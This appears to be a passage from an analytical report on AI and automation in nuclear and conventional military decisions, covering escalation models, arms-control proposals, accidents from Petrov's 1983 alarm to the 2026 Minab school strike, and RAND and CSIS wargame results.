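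Geist and Lohn see Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone now called Poseidon, as a reaction to this kind of fear. It is meant to reach the American coast by evading defences on its own. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green calculate that it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If nobody could recall it, people would lose control even though the weapon is slow, and a ceasefire on the first day wouldn't stop a nuclear explosion on the second.

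Some analysts doubt that AI will make nuclear forces easy to destroy. If a satellite passes over a road every 24 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 km/h can move 16 km between passes. To sink a submarine, a navy has to detect it, identify it and follow it until an armed ship or aircraft arrives, which can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and small batteries, and they can send little data through water. The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers would have only about an 8% chance of destroying them all, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

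Ukraine has already used drones to attack Russia's nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025, drones smuggled into Russia in trucks damaged or destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It still had its land-based missiles and submarines, so the attack didn't threaten its ability to retaliate.

### Ways automation could calm a crisis

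Better information can reassure a government that nobody is attacking it. Horowitz argues that software that recognises a launch sooner could give leaders back some of the time they lose to faster missiles. A country also has less reason to try a surprise attack if it expects its rival to see it coming.

But better warning doesn't always make war less likely. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance of attack in a given crisis. Its warning system detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5% of the crises in which no attack is coming. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is 50%, so a government that acts only when the chance is at least 60% would wait.

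If better software cuts the false-alarm rate to 1%, an alarm means an 83% chance of attack, and the same government would strike first. It never acted on the old alarms, but it would now start a needless war in about 1% of crises. A government willing to strike at a 43% chance of attack would have acted on the old alarms, so the better software cuts its needless wars from about 5% of crises to 1%. Accurate warning therefore helps most when a government is already inclined to strike, and it is safest when leaders respond to an alarm by protecting their forces instead of attacking.

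Nobody will know an AI warning system's real false-alarm rate before a crisis, because there have been no nuclear missile attacks to train it on. Horowitz notes that developers would have to use simulated data. Bad data can also make a government more afraid, as it did in the early 1980s, when Soviet intelligence officers fed a computer model reports that matched their leaders' suspicions. Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops thought a good AI adviser might prevent human errors in a crisis, but that an enemy could hack it or feed it false data.

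Uncrewed weapons can also reduce deaths in the first clash. In June 2019 Iran shot down an expensive American surveillance drone. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off, saying an expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He might have decided differently if Iran had killed a crew.

But Altmann and Sauer worry, as does Sacks, that leaders will use force more readily when they risk no lives of their own. Both effects can occur together. If using drones cuts the chance that a clash leads to serious fighting from 5% to 1%, but clashes become more than five times as common, the overall risk still rises.

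Defences lower the risk when they reduce what an enemy could gain from surprise. Such defences can include automatic interceptors around airfields, networks that reroute messages after an attack, and uncrewed aircraft that relay messages when satellites fail. In the table, a better defence raises the threshold for striking first from 60% to 75%. A shield that also protects a country against retaliation can have the opposite effect. It reduces the losses the country would suffer after attacking first by more than it reduces the losses from being attacked, so the threshold falls to 50%. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles in 1972 partly for this reason.

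Finally, leaders may be cautious because they don't trust the machines. Horowitz argues that armed forces want weapons that work, and that leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about the right amount. The early period of too much trust is the most dangerous. Slightly too much distrust could be useful because officers would double-check a missile warning, but they might also ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

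Competition can weaken this caution. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no AI arms race, but that countries which believe in one may cut corners on testing. Hegseth's instruction to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" is the kind of pressure that could lead to this.

### Does a secure nuclear force make governments cautious?

Horowitz mainly argues that governments automate their nuclear forces more dangerously when they are less confident of being able to retaliate. A government that is sure of its second-strike capability gains little from taking risks to act faster, but one that fears losing its missiles or leaders in the first minutes may accept a higher risk of accidents to ensure it can still retaliate.

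North Korea fits this claim well. It has a small arsenal and good reason to fear an attack on its leadership. A law it passed in 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system, though the law doesn't specify whether a machine would launch the strike. The United States fits too. It has a large submarine force, and in its 2022 nuclear policy it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

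Former officers disagree about how the Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", worked and whether it was ever fully in use. In most accounts, someone had to switch it on during a crisis, and it then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If it detected them and lost contact with the general staff, it waited between 15 minutes and an hour, then passed launch authority to officers in a bunker.

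The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, so by most measures its second-strike capability was strong. The claim still holds if confidence means how secure leaders feel, because Soviet leaders feared that an attack would kill them before they could respond. But outsiders can't easily measure that feeling, and inferring it from how much a government automates would make the claim circular.

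Perimeter may also have made a crisis safer. Former officers said its purpose was to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to use their missiles before losing them. A leader who knew that retaliation would happen anyway could wait to see whether a warning was real. That purpose could explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, which would make little sense if the aim had been to deter Americans. An essay in War on the Rocks describes the opposite approach, in which a government tells its enemy about automated retaliation to reduce doubt about the response.

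Britain usually has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, yet it relies on a sealed letter and a human captain. Perhaps it is confident that one submarine would survive an attack, or perhaps trust in its officers matters more. Horowitz himself suggests that autocrats may automate because they don't trust their soldiers. Russia and North Korea are autocracies that also fear for their nuclear forces, so their examples don't settle which explanation is right. Experiments in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) suggest that automation makes nuclear threats somewhat more credible, which could give even a secure government a reason to automate.

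The claim is a reasonable guide to which arsenals to worry about, but nobody has tested it well, because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and so much is secret. It also doesn't apply to conventional weapons. The United States, for example, has one of the world's most secure nuclear forces and is automating its conventional forces as fast as it can. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that Horowitz saw "some risk" in automating early warning but a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional forces, partly because a country fighting at machine speed can also lose faster.

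### The race as a dilemma

Even if two governments understand these dangers, competition may push them to remove human checks. The table gives each government's result from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with one's own result first.

| | Rival keeps checks | Rival removes checks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Remove checks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the rival does, a government gets a better result by removing its own checks. Both therefore remove them and end up with 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and many officials seem to have it in mind. Lawfare reports that Vice President Vance has worried that a pause in AI development for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", though he was talking about AI in general, not weapons.

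The game changes if removing the checks is dangerous even for a side that does it alone. Suppose accidents reduce that side's result from 4 to 2.5. Each government then does best by keeping its checks as long as it expects the other to do the same, so the outcome depends on trust. Nuclear launch is probably closer to this second game, since a country with secure submarines gains little from automating. Drone swarms that meet at close range may be closer to the first, because the slower swarm could be destroyed. Automatic guns on ships fit neither game, because two navies can both have them without making each other much less safe.

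### Rules that protect decision time

Governments have tried several ways to resolve this dilemma, most of which keep a person in charge without giving that person more time. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. But the agreement doesn't give a president who has six minutes to decide any more time, and it doesn't cover the software that warns or advises him. It is also a statement by two leaders, which their successors can abandon.

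The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, isn't legally binding. About 60 countries support it, but China and Russia don't. It calls on governments to test their systems, train users to avoid automation bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These steps would help people use whatever time they have. An operator would have time to switch off a drone that malfunctions for an hour, but not to stop two swarms that destroy each other in ten seconds. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

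Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems that could give leaders more time. His model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on notifications and other procedures to avoid misunderstandings. He thinks it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. A modern version might require countries to announce where they are operating autonomous vessels and to call at once if one malfunctions. The other side could learn from a two-minute call what its intelligence analysts would need hours to work out. Such calls would be most useful in peacetime, since a wartime enemy would have little reason to believe them.

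The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies only to American forces. Its January 2023 text, which Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update, required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempted from this review some supervised systems that defend ships and bases, because attacks on them may be too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The directive also required a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input before continuing, which is a kind of circuit breaker. It did not set a minimum time for any decision, so the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it required could mean a few seconds.

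A broader set of rules may come from the United Nations. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The agreement doesn't yet protect time for human decisions, but the text could eventually require a person to choose or approve each target. Altmann and Sauer argued for a binding ban of this kind in 2017.

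### What if rivals cheat?

The usual objection to such rules is that China or Russia would sign them and then cheat. Altmann and Sauer accept that cheating would be easy. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in a software setting, which a government could change back minutes after an inspection.

They propose putting a "glass box" in every relevant weapon to securely record its sensor data and its operators' commands. If others suspected a government of a violation, it would have to give encrypted records to an international body. This might discourage routine cheating in small conflicts. It would do much less to prevent a surprise attack, because the records would arrive after the attack and a government at war could withhold them.

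In some cases, though, a rival's cheating is not a reason to copy it. If Russia secretly automated its nuclear retaliation, an American president whose submarines could still respond would be no safer with an automated system, and would add a second machine that could start a war by mistake. A sensible agreement could also let navies keep their automatic guns, so a cheater would gain no advantage from having them.

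For swarms, which are the hard case, governments could agree on something easier to check than software, such as distance. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 5 km in three minutes and 50 km in 30 minutes. If checks catch an error after five minutes on average, about 55% of errors would go uncaught for three minutes, but only about one in 400 would go uncaught for 30 minutes. Radar and satellites could often show whether the ships carrying the drones were staying 50 km apart. Altmann and Sauer considered limits on how closely swarms interact but thought governments would reject them because they would lose too much military capability. Under a distance rule, a navy that follows its rival's ships closely in peacetime, as the American and Chinese navies both do, would have to stop, or at least keep swarms off the ships it uses for this.

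## Accidents and near misses with automated and AI-assisted systems

Crews used automatic warning and air-defence systems long before modern AI, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes almost to the second. The best inquiries establish how long people had to decide, what the system showed them and how they interpreted it, so we can ask whether a faster or slower system would have prevented the mistake.

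### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system called Oko signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then as many as four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell his superiors. Soviet leaders would need much of the roughly 30 minutes before any missiles arrived to decide how to respond. By his own account, Petrov made up his mind within minutes and reported a false alarm.

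Petrov was right that the warning was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellite's view in a way its designers had not allowed for. He doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and because he knew the system was new and unreliable. Ground radars had detected nothing, but they couldn't have detected a real missile until it had been flying for some time. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

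An automatic link from Oko to the Soviet missile forces could have been catastrophic. Faster confirmation would have helped. Engineers later dealt with the fault by comparing Oko's data with data from a satellite in a different orbit, which is also a form of automation. Petrov's reasoning might have failed against another kind of attack, since a strike meant to kill the leadership could begin with only a few missiles.

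It is hard to know how close the alarm came to causing a war, because the Soviet Union never published an inquiry and most of the details come from Petrov and from his former commander, who revealed the incident in the 1990s. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several sources.

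### USS Vincennes, 1988

A quicker response might have saved some of the 37 sailors who died in the 1987 attack on the USS Stark. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. After the attack, the Navy reminded its captains that they didn't have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The cruiser USS Vincennes was operating under that guidance on 3 July 1988, when it shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

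The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The times and altitudes below come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which combines testimony with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | Altitude in Aegis | In the ship's control room |
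|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 63 km | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military code, and the crew labels the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 54 km | 7,000 ft | An officer stands up and says it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to show he has heard |
| 06:52 | 37 km | 10,000 ft | The captain had planned to fire at this distance but waits |
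| 06:53 | 30 km | 11,230 ft | A sailor soon starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 19 km | 12,950 ft | The ship fires two missiles |

The crew had about seven minutes between detecting the airliner and hitting it. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell off desks.

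Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's civilian identification code and steady climb, but the crew misreported both. The operator who reported a military code had left his identification equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, and had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. In the last half-minute, a sailor repeatedly warned that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his screen showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists thought that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected.

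Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last false report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it probably wasn't decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings.

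Automating two small tasks could have prevented both mistakes. The identification equipment could have followed the aircraft automatically, and the captain's large screens, which couldn't display altitude, could have shown that it was climbing. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into the change to the screens.

But a ship that fired automatically might also have shot down the airliner. Aegis couldn't distinguish an airliner from a fighter, so its response would have depended on the rules the crew had entered. A rule against firing on climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved flight 655, but a rule to fire at any aircraft that came within 37 km and ignored warnings would have destroyed it sooner than Rogers did.

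The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier because his ship wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't heading straight for it.

The Navy was investigating its own people, and Crowe acknowledged only in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Still, the inquiry was far more accurate than the first official account. Crowe initially said the aircraft was diving, at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

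### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot software made mistakes that its crews failed to catch. On 22 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery.

The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, apparently without warning the men on board, so the aircraft didn't answer the battery's signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The British board of inquiry thought the software's definition of an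 anti-radiation missile was also much too broad for a war against Iraq.

A slower response would probably have saved the Tornado. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft, because its flight path was changing. But if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. American investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)).

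Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. This safeguard failed on 2 April. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. A press account of the official findings, reposted by the AI Incident Database, says instead that the battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile.

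Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years, mostly blames the organisation. He had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army neither fully fixed the problem nor trained its crews to watch for it, and instead taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, even if someone is at the controls.

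The Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did.

Two of the 11 American engagements, or 18%, therefore hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The first rate is so much higher because there were more than 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and nothing else had changed, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2% of engagements.

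This favours automatic defence against a large Chinese attack. However, there might be more than two mistakes, because such an attack would bring more jamming, more false tracks and less time to check each one. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder for the Patriot in this way and recommended giving operators more control.

After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The order protected friendly aircraft, but crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask. Hawley thinks the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war, and that the coalition was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

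### Ukraine International flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner a few minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The unit had a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles.

According to Iranian investigators, the crew moved the vehicle about 100 metres before dawn and didn't realign it properly, so it showed every target about 107 degrees off its true direction. The airliner began its take-off run at 06:11, and the operator fired the first missile shortly before 06:15, according to FlightGlobal. Iran's *Factual Report* puts his detection of the target at the equivalent of 06:13:56 Tehran time, so he had about a minute at most before firing.

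The radar had detected a real aircraft, but the misalignment made it appear to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. The operator reported it to his command as a threat and received no answer. He fired a missile without the explicit order that Iranian procedure required, as WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) recounts. He later fired a second.

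The military's coordination centre had cleared Flight PS752 to depart, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), but the launcher's operator did not have that information. A faster link between the centre and the launcher could have saved the passengers, as could software that locked the missiles until the crew had checked the vehicle's alignment. The operator could also have saved them by following the existing rule to hold fire when nobody answered.

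Iran's military had an interest in blaming one operator and one bad setting. A Canadian government team argued in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment, since the unit had very likely consulted them about earlier departures. In *Command and Control Failures*, the team also called Iran's account of the vehicle's move unsubstantiated. If the team is right, commanders had hours to find the error before the final minute.

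### Lavender in Gaza

Petrov and the air-defence crews all faced what looked like an attack in progress. Officers who use targeting software often don't, because many of the people and buildings on their lists pose no immediate threat to them.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His main sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said that the army had approved the program's wide use after checking several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. One of the six, the officer quoted by Hill and Gerras, gave each target 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target was a man. Two of the officers said that early in the war the army also accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant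 it killed.

The Israeli army replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The army has not published records of how often analysts rejected a name or how long they took.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake, and checking that a target was a man would have caught few of these mistakes. Ten minutes per name would have allowed a more serious check. At that rate, 20 officers working eight hours a day would have needed about 39 days to check every name, and some militants might have escaped or attacked in the meantime. But Israeli commanders themselves set the pace, decided that 90% accuracy was enough, and chose how many civilian deaths to accept,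 and a faster program would not have improved any of those decisions.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Satellite images show the school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and walls separated it from the compound by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

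The reasons for the strike are less certain, because they are known mainly from unnamed officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The officials said that US intelligence still classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Bloomberg reported that one analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but had recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

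The officials also said some staff at US Central Command had relied too much on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Maven had reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, though the officials couldn't say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

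Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told reporters that the function had already caught some anomalies. If it works well, it could help prevent this kind of mistake without slowing staff down much.

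Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

The officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day had left less time to finalise targets. But the United States chose when to attack, and the school's record had been wrong for about nine years. Officers could have taken another day to check the list, though the attack might then have been less of a surprise.

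In May 1999, long before Maven, American forces made a similar mistake when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The strike happened because they had located their intended target wrongly and their databases still listed the embassy at an old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target, but his warnings didn't stop the strike. Old data can cause such a disaster without AI, though AI can carry an old error through more of the process before anyone looks at it.

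Hegseth promised in March that the Pentagon would share the truth about Minab "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). The officials said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Some March reports that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, such as ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), described only leaked preliminary findings.

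In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). Without the Pentagon's report, outsiders can't tell whether Maven's AI recommended the school or passed on a bad entry that people had already approved.

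### Accidents that didn't happen

Famous accidents are not a random sample. Investigators study the loss of an airliner with 290 dead, but seldom study cases where a crew doubted its screen, waited and turned out to be right. Successful engagements also get much less study. Hawley mentions reports of several near misses between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War but gives no count. The 2003 Patriot figures are unusual because they include the successes, the mistakes and the number of friendly flights. No comparable public figures exist for Lavender or Maven.

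People also make these mistakes with little or no automation involved. On 1 September 1983, three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet pilot shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people, although Soviet air defences had been tracking it on and off for about two hours. In 2003 the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Researchers would need to compare crews with and without automation in similar conditions to find out whether it makes such mistakes more or less common, and wars rarely allow that comparison.

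None of these incidents by itself started a war between great powers, but only Petrov's alarm and the Belgrade bombing involved two rival great powers. Even six such accidents without a war would be weak evidence about the next one. If each had a 39% chance of starting a war, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the six did.

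## Experiments and games with human players on AI and escalation

Researchers can rarely compare people with and without automation under similar conditions in war, but they can in games and experiments. RAND and CSIS have both used games to study AI and escalation, and their results seem to conflict. RAND concluded that fast autonomous systems had caused unintended escalation. CSIS found that players handled a crisis much the same way whether or not they knew how their rival used AI.

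### RAND's game and the puzzling blockade

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame set in a future East Asia that China dominates. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, and every country had AI and autonomous weapons, as lead author Yuna Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives this sequence of events:

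1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The carrier was so old-fashioned that this had little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to work fully automatically. China only watched.
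3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations against Japanese shipping and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths of the game.
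6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of inadvertent escalation, but it is hard to see where speed mattered in this sequence. Blockading a port and hunting submarines take hours or days, and Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. The machines may have sped up individual steps, such as shooting down an aircraft, but the Sasakawa account mostly attributes the escalation to other causes: the American side couldn't work out what the AI's blockade was for, and attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft felt less serious than attacking people. Both problems would remain even if the machines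 took an hour over every decision.

Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. That didn't happen, because destroying robots led to people's deaths. Wong said of the first deaths, "It was a different game after that."

RAND's explanation depends on both who makes the decisions and who is in danger. RAND expects the least escalation when people make the decisions and mostly machines are in the field, because a misjudgement then means lost equipment, and the most when machines make the decisions and mostly people are in the field. The American and Japanese forces were closer to the safer arrangement and China's to the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China for much of the game, and an advocate of machine speed could fairly point out that China was ahead when play stopped.

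One game can't test this explanation, because each side had only one arrangement and the two sides also had different aims. RAND calls its report exploratory. Few runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

Players also tried to signal resolve by changing how autonomous their weapons were. The automatic missile defences in the Senkaku exercise may have been one such attempt, although it had no visible effect on China. Such signals are probably easier to send in a game than at sea, because an umpire can tell the other side how autonomous the weapons are.

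### The CSIS games

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games from early 2023 that worked as a randomised trial. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They all advised Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a dispute at sea with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a nuclear attack. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China.

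CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned how capable that AI was. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how Purple used it in making decisions.

In the first round, each player responded to a growing crisis by choosing three measures from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military options. In the second round, Purple struck two of Orange's bases, killing perhaps 20 of Orange's troops and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's intelligence satellites, warning radars and bomber bases and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

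The two groups did not differ significantly in the kind or strength of their first response, in which part of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or in how much nuclear risk they saw. More than 60% of each group combined several kinds of pressure in the first round. CSIS concluded that AI is as likely to calm a crisis as to worsen it.

The one exception came in the third round, when players who knew less about Purple's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks, arguing that a hard blow might end the fighting sooner. Ignorance of a rival's AI may therefore be dangerous once a war has begun. But CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups. If knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level.

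### What the CSIS result leaves open

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS varied what players knew, not how fast events happened. Both groups faced a rival with AI and had the same amount of time. If machine speed made players twice as likely to start a war, these games would not have shown it. CSIS suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI, which would at least show whether facing AI matters.

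Purple's moves also followed a script, so both groups faced the same attacks and were easier to compare. But Purple escalated whatever the players did, so they could neither calm the crisis with a mild response nor worsen it with a harsh one. A scripted rival can't react, so the study couldn't reproduce the trouble in RAND's game, which came from each side reacting to moves it hadn't expected.

The groups were also small. With about 15 players in each, a standard test reliably detects only differences of around 50 percentage points, such as 25% of one group choosing a military strike and 75% of the other. If the true shares were 40% and 60%, the test would detect the difference only about one time in five. CSIS would have needed nearly 100 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even that figure assumes that each player decided alone. These players discussed the crisis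 in their groups, so one persuasive person could have changed several answers.

Some of the differences between the groups were fairly large, though CSIS couldn't distinguish them from chance. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest measures ten times, and the others did so four times. Medium-strength measures made up 36% of choices in the informed group and 60% in the other. CSIS thinks the less informed players may have been probing Purple's capabilities. If a larger trial confirmed this, governments would have a reason to tell their rivals something about their military AI.

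In the discussions, players wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft to see what Purple was doing, but worried that Purple's automated warning system might mistake the flights for preparations for an attack. Some of the informed players wanted to disrupt Purple's decision-making to slow the crisis and give people a chance to respond. Others pointed out that cutting Purple's communications could leave its software giving advice based on old information. These experienced players looked for ways to gain time, but the games gave them time to discuss their options.

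*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022), a survey experiment with American national security practitioners, starts from the idea that practitioners may see an algorithm's judgements and actions differently from a person's. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, it found that the use of AI by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected decisions in a crisis. This conflicts with the CSIS result more directly than the RAND game does, but the two studies asked different questions. Someone may react strongly to learning that a machine did something, yet care little about how capable the machine is.

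### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Better-controlled evidence supports what RAND saw after the first deaths. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) asked national security professionals to respond to the shooting down of an American military aircraft. He ran almost identical games, randomly telling players that the aircraft was either a drone or crewed.

Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed retaliatory strikes, while no team that lost a drone did. One participant explained, "If they shot our service members, we retaliate." A few games can be enough to detect a difference this large. For example, if four teams lost a drone, four lost a crewed aircraft, and four of the eight proposed retaliation, all four would be in the crewed group by chance only one time in 70.

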